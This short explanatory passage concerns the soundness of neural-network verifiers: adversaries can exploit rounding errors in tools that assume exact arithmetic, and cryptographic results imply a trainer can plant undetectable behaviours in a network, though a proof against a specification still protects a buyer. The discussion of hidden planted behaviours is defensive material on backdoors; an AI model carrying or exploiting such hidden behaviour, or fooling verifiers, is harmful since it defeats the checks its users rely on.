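A verifier's soundness can fail when an opponent knows its weaknesses. For example, rounding can invalidate the guarantees of tools that assume exact arithmetic. Such an error might never matter in ordinary use, but an opponent can search for inputs where it does.

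Cryptographic results imply that someone who trains a network can plant some behaviours that no efficient method can find. A buyer who insists on a proof would still be protected if the specification forbade the planted behaviour, because no valid proof can show that a network lacks a behaviour it has.
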